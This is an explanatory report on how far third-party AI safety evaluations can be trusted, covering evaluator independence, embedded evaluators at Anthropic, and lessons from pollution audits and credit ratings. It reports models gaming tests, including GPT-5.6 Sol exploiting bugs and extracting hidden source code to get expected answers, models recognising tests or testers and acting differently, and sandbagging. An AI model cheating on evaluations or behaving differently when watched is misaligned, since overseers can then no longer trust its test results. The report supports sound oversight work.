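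*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what exactly is being claimed, what the test measured, and whether the two match. The paper applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning. A claim can therefore cite a respected benchmark without being well supported by it. The paper warns that tests that don't measure what matters for safety could lead to false security about unsafe systems or needless restrictions on safe ones.

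### Models that recognise a test or a tester

An AI model can pick up signs that it is in a test and respond differently, so a passed test may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research analysed 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators saw signs of test recognition in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but said its test scenarios urgently needed to become more realistic.

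Models can also recognise who they are talking to. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already shows the model the user's email address, so the researchers could supply identities much as the model would receive them in normal use.

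With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also marked other answers slightly more harshly. These averages are small, but the shifts were larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. In a narrower comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed lower confidence to her than to ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin.

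In the main experiment, an automated judge found that the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials and being in a test in only 1.5%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed that they had recognised somebody, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones. One exception is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which still mentioned the user in 63% of its reasoning.

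The study doesn't show that models cheat on safety tests. Outright refusal rates barely changed on average, the researchers chose the famous names by hand and favoured safety specialists, and in most tasks models made predictions or assigned grades. The shifts also didn't all favour the model. On borderline requests, Claude gave Askell more substantive help than it gave ordinary users, and gave the linguist Emily Bender less. A famous tester might therefore find more or fewer problems than an unknown one. A more practical worry is that many tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones.

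If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a positive control can mislead too. Testers may catch 95% of their reference models but far fewer of the models that recognise the test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Steinhardt objected that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, which is a reason to run tests and also sample real conversations.

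### One test, three figures

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on scoring, even when everyone agrees about what the model did. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run. A longer horizon means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model, so a low figure is reassuring.

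GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
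|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has some merit. A customer who wants working software would call a cheating attempt a failure. Someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal could care more that it found a way around the rules. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, even though it sounds neutral. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

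Journalists wrote different but fair headlines about the same evaluation. eWeek led with the scoring rules, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* stressed the failed measurement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* stressed the cheating. A marketing department could have picked the 11.3-hour figure, which Transformer puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and a critic one more than twenty times as high. A reader who saw only one figure would have had no reason to suspect there were others.

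METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so "METR tested the model and found it below the danger threshold" would be true but would wrongly imply that the finding came from METR's own test.

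METR found some reassurance in the misbehaviour because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents. This suggested to METR that more worrying tendencies would also have come to light. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that telling whether such a drop was good or bad news would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

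### What a good pass can support

Kaur accepts most of these criticisms but argues that they don't make safety tests close to worthless. If a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. Even a run with one harmful answer favours the lower rate by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. A newspaper that reported the one harmful answer as proof of danger would be misreading a result that favours the safer rate.

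For very rare harms, the same method needs impractically long tests. Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author at a security company, and its harm rates are assumptions, but the mathematics is elementary and easy to check. Other methods can use small tests to forecast risk at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, then projected the risk from the worst requests in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that the larger set resembles the smaller one and that attackers don't adapt, so it doesn't solve the problem of determined attackers.

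People who dismiss tests also need something better to rely on. A developer's reputation and good intentions are harder to check than a test result, and months of ordinary use provide little evidence about rare or deliberate misuse. Tests can at least reveal failures that nobody expected, as METR's did.

Passing a well-designed safety test supports a limited claim about a particular model and a particular risk. In its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR considered two threats, automated AI research and "rogue replication", and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to those two. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. These findings don't support a claim that the model wouldn't help a poisoner.

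Suppose the team in the six-month engagement tested the version on sale and caught 19 of 20 reference models with the same procedure. A hospital that had put the chance of a serious flaw of that kind at 20% should lower it to about 1.2% after the model passes. If the sensitivity were only 75%, the figure would be about 6%, so the pass is good evidence in either case.

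## What makes an evaluator independent

The hospital can lower its estimate that far only if the team was free to run a thorough test and report a failure. Both depend partly on the developer, which gives the team access, often pays for the work and may have a say in what the team publishes. When a developer calls its evaluator "independent", a reader can usually infer that the two are separate organisations, but little else about their arrangement.

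Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can be strong on one and weak on another.

| Part | Strong arrangement | Weak arrangement | What the weak arrangement can do to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and money | The evaluator has no stake in the developer and no other business with it, and its income doesn't depend on the result | The developer part-owns the evaluator, is a big client, or pays more for a pass | The evaluator reads doubtful results kindly |
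| Choice of scope | The evaluator picks the risks and methods | The developer picks them | The model earns an honest pass on the risk least likely to cause embarrassment |
| Access | The evaluator sees what the developer's own risk staff see | The evaluator gets the public chat window | The evaluator misses flaws, or mistakes something harmless for a danger |
| Time | The evaluator can design tests, run them and repeat them after fixes | The evaluator has a few days before launch | The evaluator drops the slowest tests |
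| Editorial control | The evaluator writes and publishes its own report | The developer approves the text or publishes only its own summary | The developer softens or blocks bad news |
| Redaction rights | Both sides agree narrow categories beforehand, and the evaluator can object in public | The developer can remove whatever it calls confidential | Readers get a conclusion without the evidence that would qualify it |
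| Personal ties | Nobody on the team has close ties to the developer's staff | Evaluators assess friends, partners or possible future employers | Evaluators stop asking awkward questions, perhaps without noticing |

Even a scrupulous evaluator is more likely to miss problems when the scope is narrow, access is poor or time is short. A reader can therefore give less weight to a pass from a rushed test without suspecting anybody of dishonesty, and the developer couldn't solve that problem by hiring more honest testers. Money and personal ties can also bias an evaluator's judgement, and evidence from other industries suggests that payment by the client does bias it. Even when the evaluator's findings are right, a developer that controls the report can hide them.

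### Scope and access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several uses for outside assessments, including confirming the developer's own results and contributing the assessor's own methods. Confirming results can expose mistakes and invented numbers, but it misses the problems that the original test missed. For example, if the developer tested only in English, an assessor who reruns the test won't discover that a safeguard fails in Welsh.

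METR's access to OpenAI's models has varied widely between evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, cites METR's preliminary evaluation of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning a model deliberately underperforming on a test, and that it had limited access to information about the model. It had much deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning. METR was just as separate from OpenAI when it evaluated o3, but it was less able to detect sandbagging.

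Better access can also prevent false alarms. A tester who sees only that a model wrote an alarming plan might call the model dangerous, while a tester with the developer's internal records might find that a monitoring system reliably stops such plans.

Evaluators also need to keep some things from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, an evaluator's independence and results can be hard to trust. For example, a developer who sees the test questions can train its model on them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology, keeps one set of questions to itself and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A large gap could mean the other questions have leaked. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't adjust a model to individual questions.

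### AEF-1 and four days with GPT-6 Astra

AEF-1 is a standard of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, and SecureBio helped develop it. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, METR and Transluce are among its early adopters.

SecureBio describes how it meets the standard under five headings:

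- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It says in its public report if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no funding for others. It discloses which, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
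- **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. Developers see the report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods and results.** It reports which tests it ran, on which versions and with what settings, how long it had, and how any shortfall probably affected its judgement of the risk.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds protected intellectual property and details that could help someone cause harm. Developers cannot redact a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

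These conditions cover most of the parts in the table, but an evaluator can apply the standard and still work under poor terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports on SecureBio's disclosure about its pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. The disclosure cites AEF-1, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

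SecureBio therefore had a fifth of that time, the same four days as the hypothetical consultancy with its chat window. The two engagements would still differ a lot, because specialists who arrive with questions they have already written and tried on other models can do more in four days than newcomers can in a month. The 20 days is also a rule of thumb, and a shorter test can still produce useful results. But a clean result from a shorter, narrower test supports less confidence than one from the full assessment. If a developer or a journalist wrote that SecureBio had assessed Astra "under the AEF-1 standard", it would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the conditions were good, when the standard's main contribution in this case was to require SecureBio to disclose that they weren't.

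Short notice seems to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power and said changing it would take legal mandates. An evaluator that turns down poor terms may leave the public with no outside test, or with one by a less demanding evaluator. It is probably better to accept the terms and publish the details, as SecureBio did, provided people read them.

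### METR's ties and the limits of disclosure

METR looks financially independent by the standards of the field. It says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it discloses that it can use companies' products without paying for all the computing power. METR acknowledged in a report that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR recounts. The access may matter more than the money, because an evaluator can't study the most advanced models unless their owners allow it. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them even if they never pay it.

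METR also disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. It has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for weighing the skills a project needs against possible bias.

Disclosures like these mostly help readers who can work out the consequences. A biosecurity researcher who reads that SecureBio had four days will have some idea which experiments it had to drop. Other readers can see that four days is less than 20, but not whether the shorter time makes the result slightly weaker or nearly useless. The shared office is even harder to interpret, because a reader would have to know who else works there, who is friends with whom, and how often friendship has swayed a verdict.

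Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is more hopeful, and says that clear reporting will help individual consumers, as well as regulators and policymakers, assess risks and compare systems. Few consumers will read the reports themselves, but they could benefit indirectly if a journalist or a consumer group does so for them.

Disclosure can also make a candid organisation look worse than a silent one. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* mentions critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those questions are fair, but a reader who compared METR's list of its own connections with another evaluator's press release might conclude that only METR had any.

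An evaluator's ties to AI developers are a reason to examine its work more closely, and that work is better evidence of bias than where its office is. METR publicised GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which an evaluator under the developer's control would be unlikely to do. We can't rule out from one report that METR would have been harsher without its connections, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the report because of those connections.

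### Control over the report

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Developers have legitimate secrets, and some details would help a malicious reader. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes. The developer may consider the method its most valuable property and withhold consent, and a report that leaves the method out will read as a vague complaint.

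An evaluator that controls its own text can at least show readers how its opinion changed. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating AI research. It then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR published both versions, with an appendix on its process and the differences between them, and promised to publish again if the final changes materially affected its opinion. If METR had published only the second version, outsiders could not have seen its original objections.

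### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. His essay was mainly about slowing how fast companies improve their models, and the evaluators would help verify any slowdown. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would offer similar access.

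Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, thought that reserving any right to redact defeated the purpose from the start. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo's objection seems too sweeping, since no company could let outsiders publish its customers' data or instructions for misuse. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because someone has to decide what counts as proprietary, and under Amodei's terms Anthropic would apparently decide.

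Six days later Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work will include testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The partnership is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

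Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic told AFP that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies, so it has a commercial interest in the reputation of the products it will evaluate. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Accenture referred NPR to those press releases, and Anthropic didn't respond.

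This doesn't mean that Faculty's staff will go easy on Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small, so they can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A consulting giant is less likely to depend on one client's fee, but it has more opportunities to sell that client something else.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, appeared on the same day as the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask companies to rely on evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations and let them say where their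 conclusions differ. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to speak to the board unfiltered. They should also be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for certain critical interests, such as security and intellectual property. They should be protected against retaliation, including by funding that continues after an unflattering report.

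Accenture's other work for Anthropic appears to breach the letter's condition on commercial business, unless that work is too small to count as "significant", a term the letter doesn't define. The condition is sensible and similar to ones used in other fields, but several signatories have a conflict of interest. They work for evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, and the condition would exclude big consultancies that could compete with those evaluators.

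### What Anthropic and the evaluators agreed in October

Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

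On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them, without revealing what they covered. The Forum's letter would not allow Anthropic to withhold the models' design, because the letter makes exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that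 Anthropic will generally try to share the design after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

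SecureBio's own principles give it control over the write-up of its public reports, but that control seems incomplete if Anthropic has to approve publication. Even if Anthropic never refuses, a reader who sees a favourable review from an evaluator in the lowest tier can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A reader who remembered the September headlines about an evaluator inside Anthropic could easily have assumed that Accenture had access that only METR had a month later. The phrase "works with independent evaluators" would describe all three arrangements.

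### Whether access is worth the risk of capture

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may adopt their point of view. Chiodo pictures them getting a badge and a desk, going to Friday drinks and finding it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Edwards called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because auditors primarily need access to people. If he is right on both counts, the contact that auditors need for an informative evaluation could also make them less impartial.

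Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

Some of the agreed terms may reduce the risk of capture. METR can put pressure on Anthropic by objecting to redactions in public, and other evaluators could notice if METR became too lenient. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be much less useful with a company observer in the room. Confidentiality may increase the risk of capture. Clubic says that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves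 fewer of the team's colleagues able to tell when its judgement is getting worse.

An evaluator who never works inside a developer's offices avoids becoming friends with its staff, but has to rely on the developer's account of how it trained a model and what went wrong along the way. For some questions, such as whether a company keeps its safety commitments, evaluators can learn very little from outside. Embedding evaluators seems worth trying for those questions, preferably alongside outside testers who have no position at the company to lose.

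### Expertise and independence in a small field

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have expertise and be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. Few people fully meet both requirements. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers.

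AI companies own the most advanced models, so the best place to learn how those models fail is inside one of these companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, or was close to someone who had, would leave many of those roles unfilled. Such a team would have no reason to favour the company but might not notice if the company misled it.

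Even organisations that want stricter auditing have financial ties to the AI industry. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has taken donations from employees of leading developers. Its director, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Decoder that the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, and people who fund a critic of their employer are unlikely to be buying leniency, but AVERI still depends partly on income from the industry it wants to hold to account.

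The conflict is less severe for some tasks than for others. Someone with no background in AI could check whether a company followed its own procedure for reporting incidents, but searching a model for hidden abilities takes rare skills. An evaluator could therefore use people with industry ties for the technical search and leave the final judgement to people without such ties. NPR quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, as saying that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators.

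### What government institutes add

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees or sell it consulting. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers tried to bypass its safeguards. The institutes published this finding even though they needed Anthropic's cooperation, since the American institute's testing depended on voluntary agreements with developers.

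The European Union has gone further with the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026. The act covers the technical means by which developers must give the Commission access to a general-purpose model, how independent experts are appointed, and proceedings that may end in a fine. No private evaluator has powers like these. The EU's code of practice for such models says that developers of the riskiest ones should give outside evaluators free access, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes, but the code leaves open how much access is appropriate.

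Governments have interests too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance for evaluators lists building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI as reasons for the work. In 2024 the head of the American institute described its joint evaluation as a step towards both preventing misuse and fuelling American innovation. An official who wants people to adopt AI may find a bad verdict inconvenient, even if the evaluation receives no money from the developer.

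The Commission also needs people who know how to use its legal powers. When it appoints independent experts, many of the best candidates will have worked for AI companies or for the few dozen organisations that already evaluate those companies.

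## How payment and selective publication change what a good verdict means

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most of the factories later studied had to hire a private firm to do it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different way to hire and pay the auditors.

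### The Gujarat trial

Under the usual system, a plant that disliked its readings could hire another auditor, even though the written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

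The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

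Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited under the usual system, which showed how often those auditors had wrongly reported a plant as compliant. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and placed 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings compliant, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new arrangement cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%.

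A rough estimate from these figures is that 34% of "compliant" readings under the usual system were wrong, compared with 8% under the new one, assuming auditors never reported a violation where there was none. The auditors' sensitivity, the share of violations they reported, rose from roughly 35% to 86%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

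Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

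Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one helped. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the money or passed it back to their clients. So the trial is good evidence for changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor together, but weaker evidence for changing only who pays.

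### Certifiers that reveal very little

A certifier can keep buyers poorly informed without telling them anything false. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that discovers the quality of sellers' goods and chooses what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

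In a simplified example, ten companies sell products worth $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million, and buyers can't tell which is which. A certifier gives all ten the same certificate. Buyers will pay $5.5 million for a certified product, because that is the average value. They assume that a company without a certificate has the worst product and offer it $1 million. The certificate is therefore worth $4.5 million to every company, and the certifier can charge nearly that much. If it published exact values instead, the company with the $2 million product would pay no more than $1 million for certification, and at least five of the ten companies would refuse to pay $4.5 million.

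Nobody has deceived the buyers in this example. They pay a fair price on average but can't tell a good product from a bad one, and the company with the best product ends up with little more than the company with the worst.

The result assumes that sellers know their own quality, that the certifier can discover it, and that the certifier keeps to its announced rule about what to reveal. It also assumes that the certifier has no competitors, and Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Finally, it assumes that quality is fixed, but *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier has to reveal information if sellers need an incentive to improve their products. In Asseyer and Weksler's model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), the most profitable design leaves some sellers without any information about their own goods. Buyers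 then can't tell whether a seller that publishes nothing had a bad result or no result.

Some certifiers publish very little. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on labelling, notes that companies that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

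### Shopping for a good rating

Credit rating agencies grade how likely an investment is to default, and the company selling the investment usually pays them. Many investments with the top grade, AAA, collapsed in 2007 and 2008. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how this could happen even though agencies care about their reputations.

In the model, the seller sees a proposed rating and pays for it only if it decides to publish. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. An agency that gives a bad investment a good rating earns a fee now, but loses future business if the investment defaults and investors realise that the agency misled them. It inflates the rating when the fee is larger than the expected loss. For example, if the agency has a 10% chance of losing $50 million in future profits,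 its expected loss is $5 million, so it would inflate the rating for a fee of $8 million but not for $3 million.

Rating agencies can profit from inflating ratings because trusting investors pay more for a highly rated investment, so its seller can afford a higher fee to the agency. Sophisticated investors know that an inflated rating is uninformative and won't pay the higher price. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings.

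A second agency can make matters worse, because the seller can ask both for a rating and publish only the better one. Under many conditions, the market in Bolton and colleagues' model works less well with two agencies than with one. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lizzeri's finding about competition, because Bolton and colleagues assume that some buyers take ratings at face value and that the seller can hide a rating it dislikes. If the seller had to pay before it saw the rating, the agency would have no reason to inflate it. The seller could still hide a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues also call for compulsory disclosure of every rating.

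Published ratings can be too favourable even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Skreta and Veldkamp, models a market where each agency's estimates are right on average, but the seller sees several and publishes the highest. Agencies nearly agree about a simple investment, so the seller gains little by shopping around, but their estimates of a complex one differ more, so the highest is more likely to be much too high. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only recently, although sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

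### Three evaluations and one published pass

The same thing could happen with AI safety tests. In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and the test catches 40% of flawed models and never fails a sound one. A pass leaves a 13% chance of a flaw. The developer could commission three independent evaluations of this quality and publish a pass if it gets at least one.

A flawed model fails all three only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so the developer has a pass to publish the other 93.6% of the time. The chance of a flaw after a published pass is then

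(0.2 × 0.936) / (0.2 × 0.936 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

The reader has learned almost nothing, even though all three evaluators did honest work. If the developer had to disclose all three results and all three were passes, the same evaluations would be much more reassuring. A flawed model passes all three only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so three passes would lower the risk that the model is flawed to about 5%.

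| What the developer does | How often a flawed model produces this result | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one evaluation, would publish any result, and reports a pass | 60% | 13% |
| Runs three and publishes a pass if it gets at least one | 93.6% | 19% |
| Runs three, discloses all of them, and all are passes | 21.6% | 5% |

The developer could issue the same press release in all three cases: "An independent evaluator tested our model and it passed." It might leave out a failure without bad motives, because tests sometimes raise false alarms and the developer may sincerely believe that the evaluator who failed its model made a mistake.

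The calculation assumes that the three tests miss flaws independently. If they all share the same blind spot, such as using only English prompts, three passes provide no more evidence than one and the risk stays at 13%. Picking the best result does no harm in that case, because a model that fails one test fails them all. Real evaluations usually fall between full independence and a completely shared blind spot.

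Selective publication is much less of a problem for a sensitive test. If each evaluation catches 95% of flawed models, the risk that a model is flawed is 3.4% after a pass picked from three evaluations, compared with 1.2% after a pass from a single evaluation. A reader who suspects the developer of hiding two failures should still find that pass reassuring. If the developer ran only one evaluation and would have published a failure, a reader who assumes it hid other results is too suspicious.

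### Website seals and weak applicants

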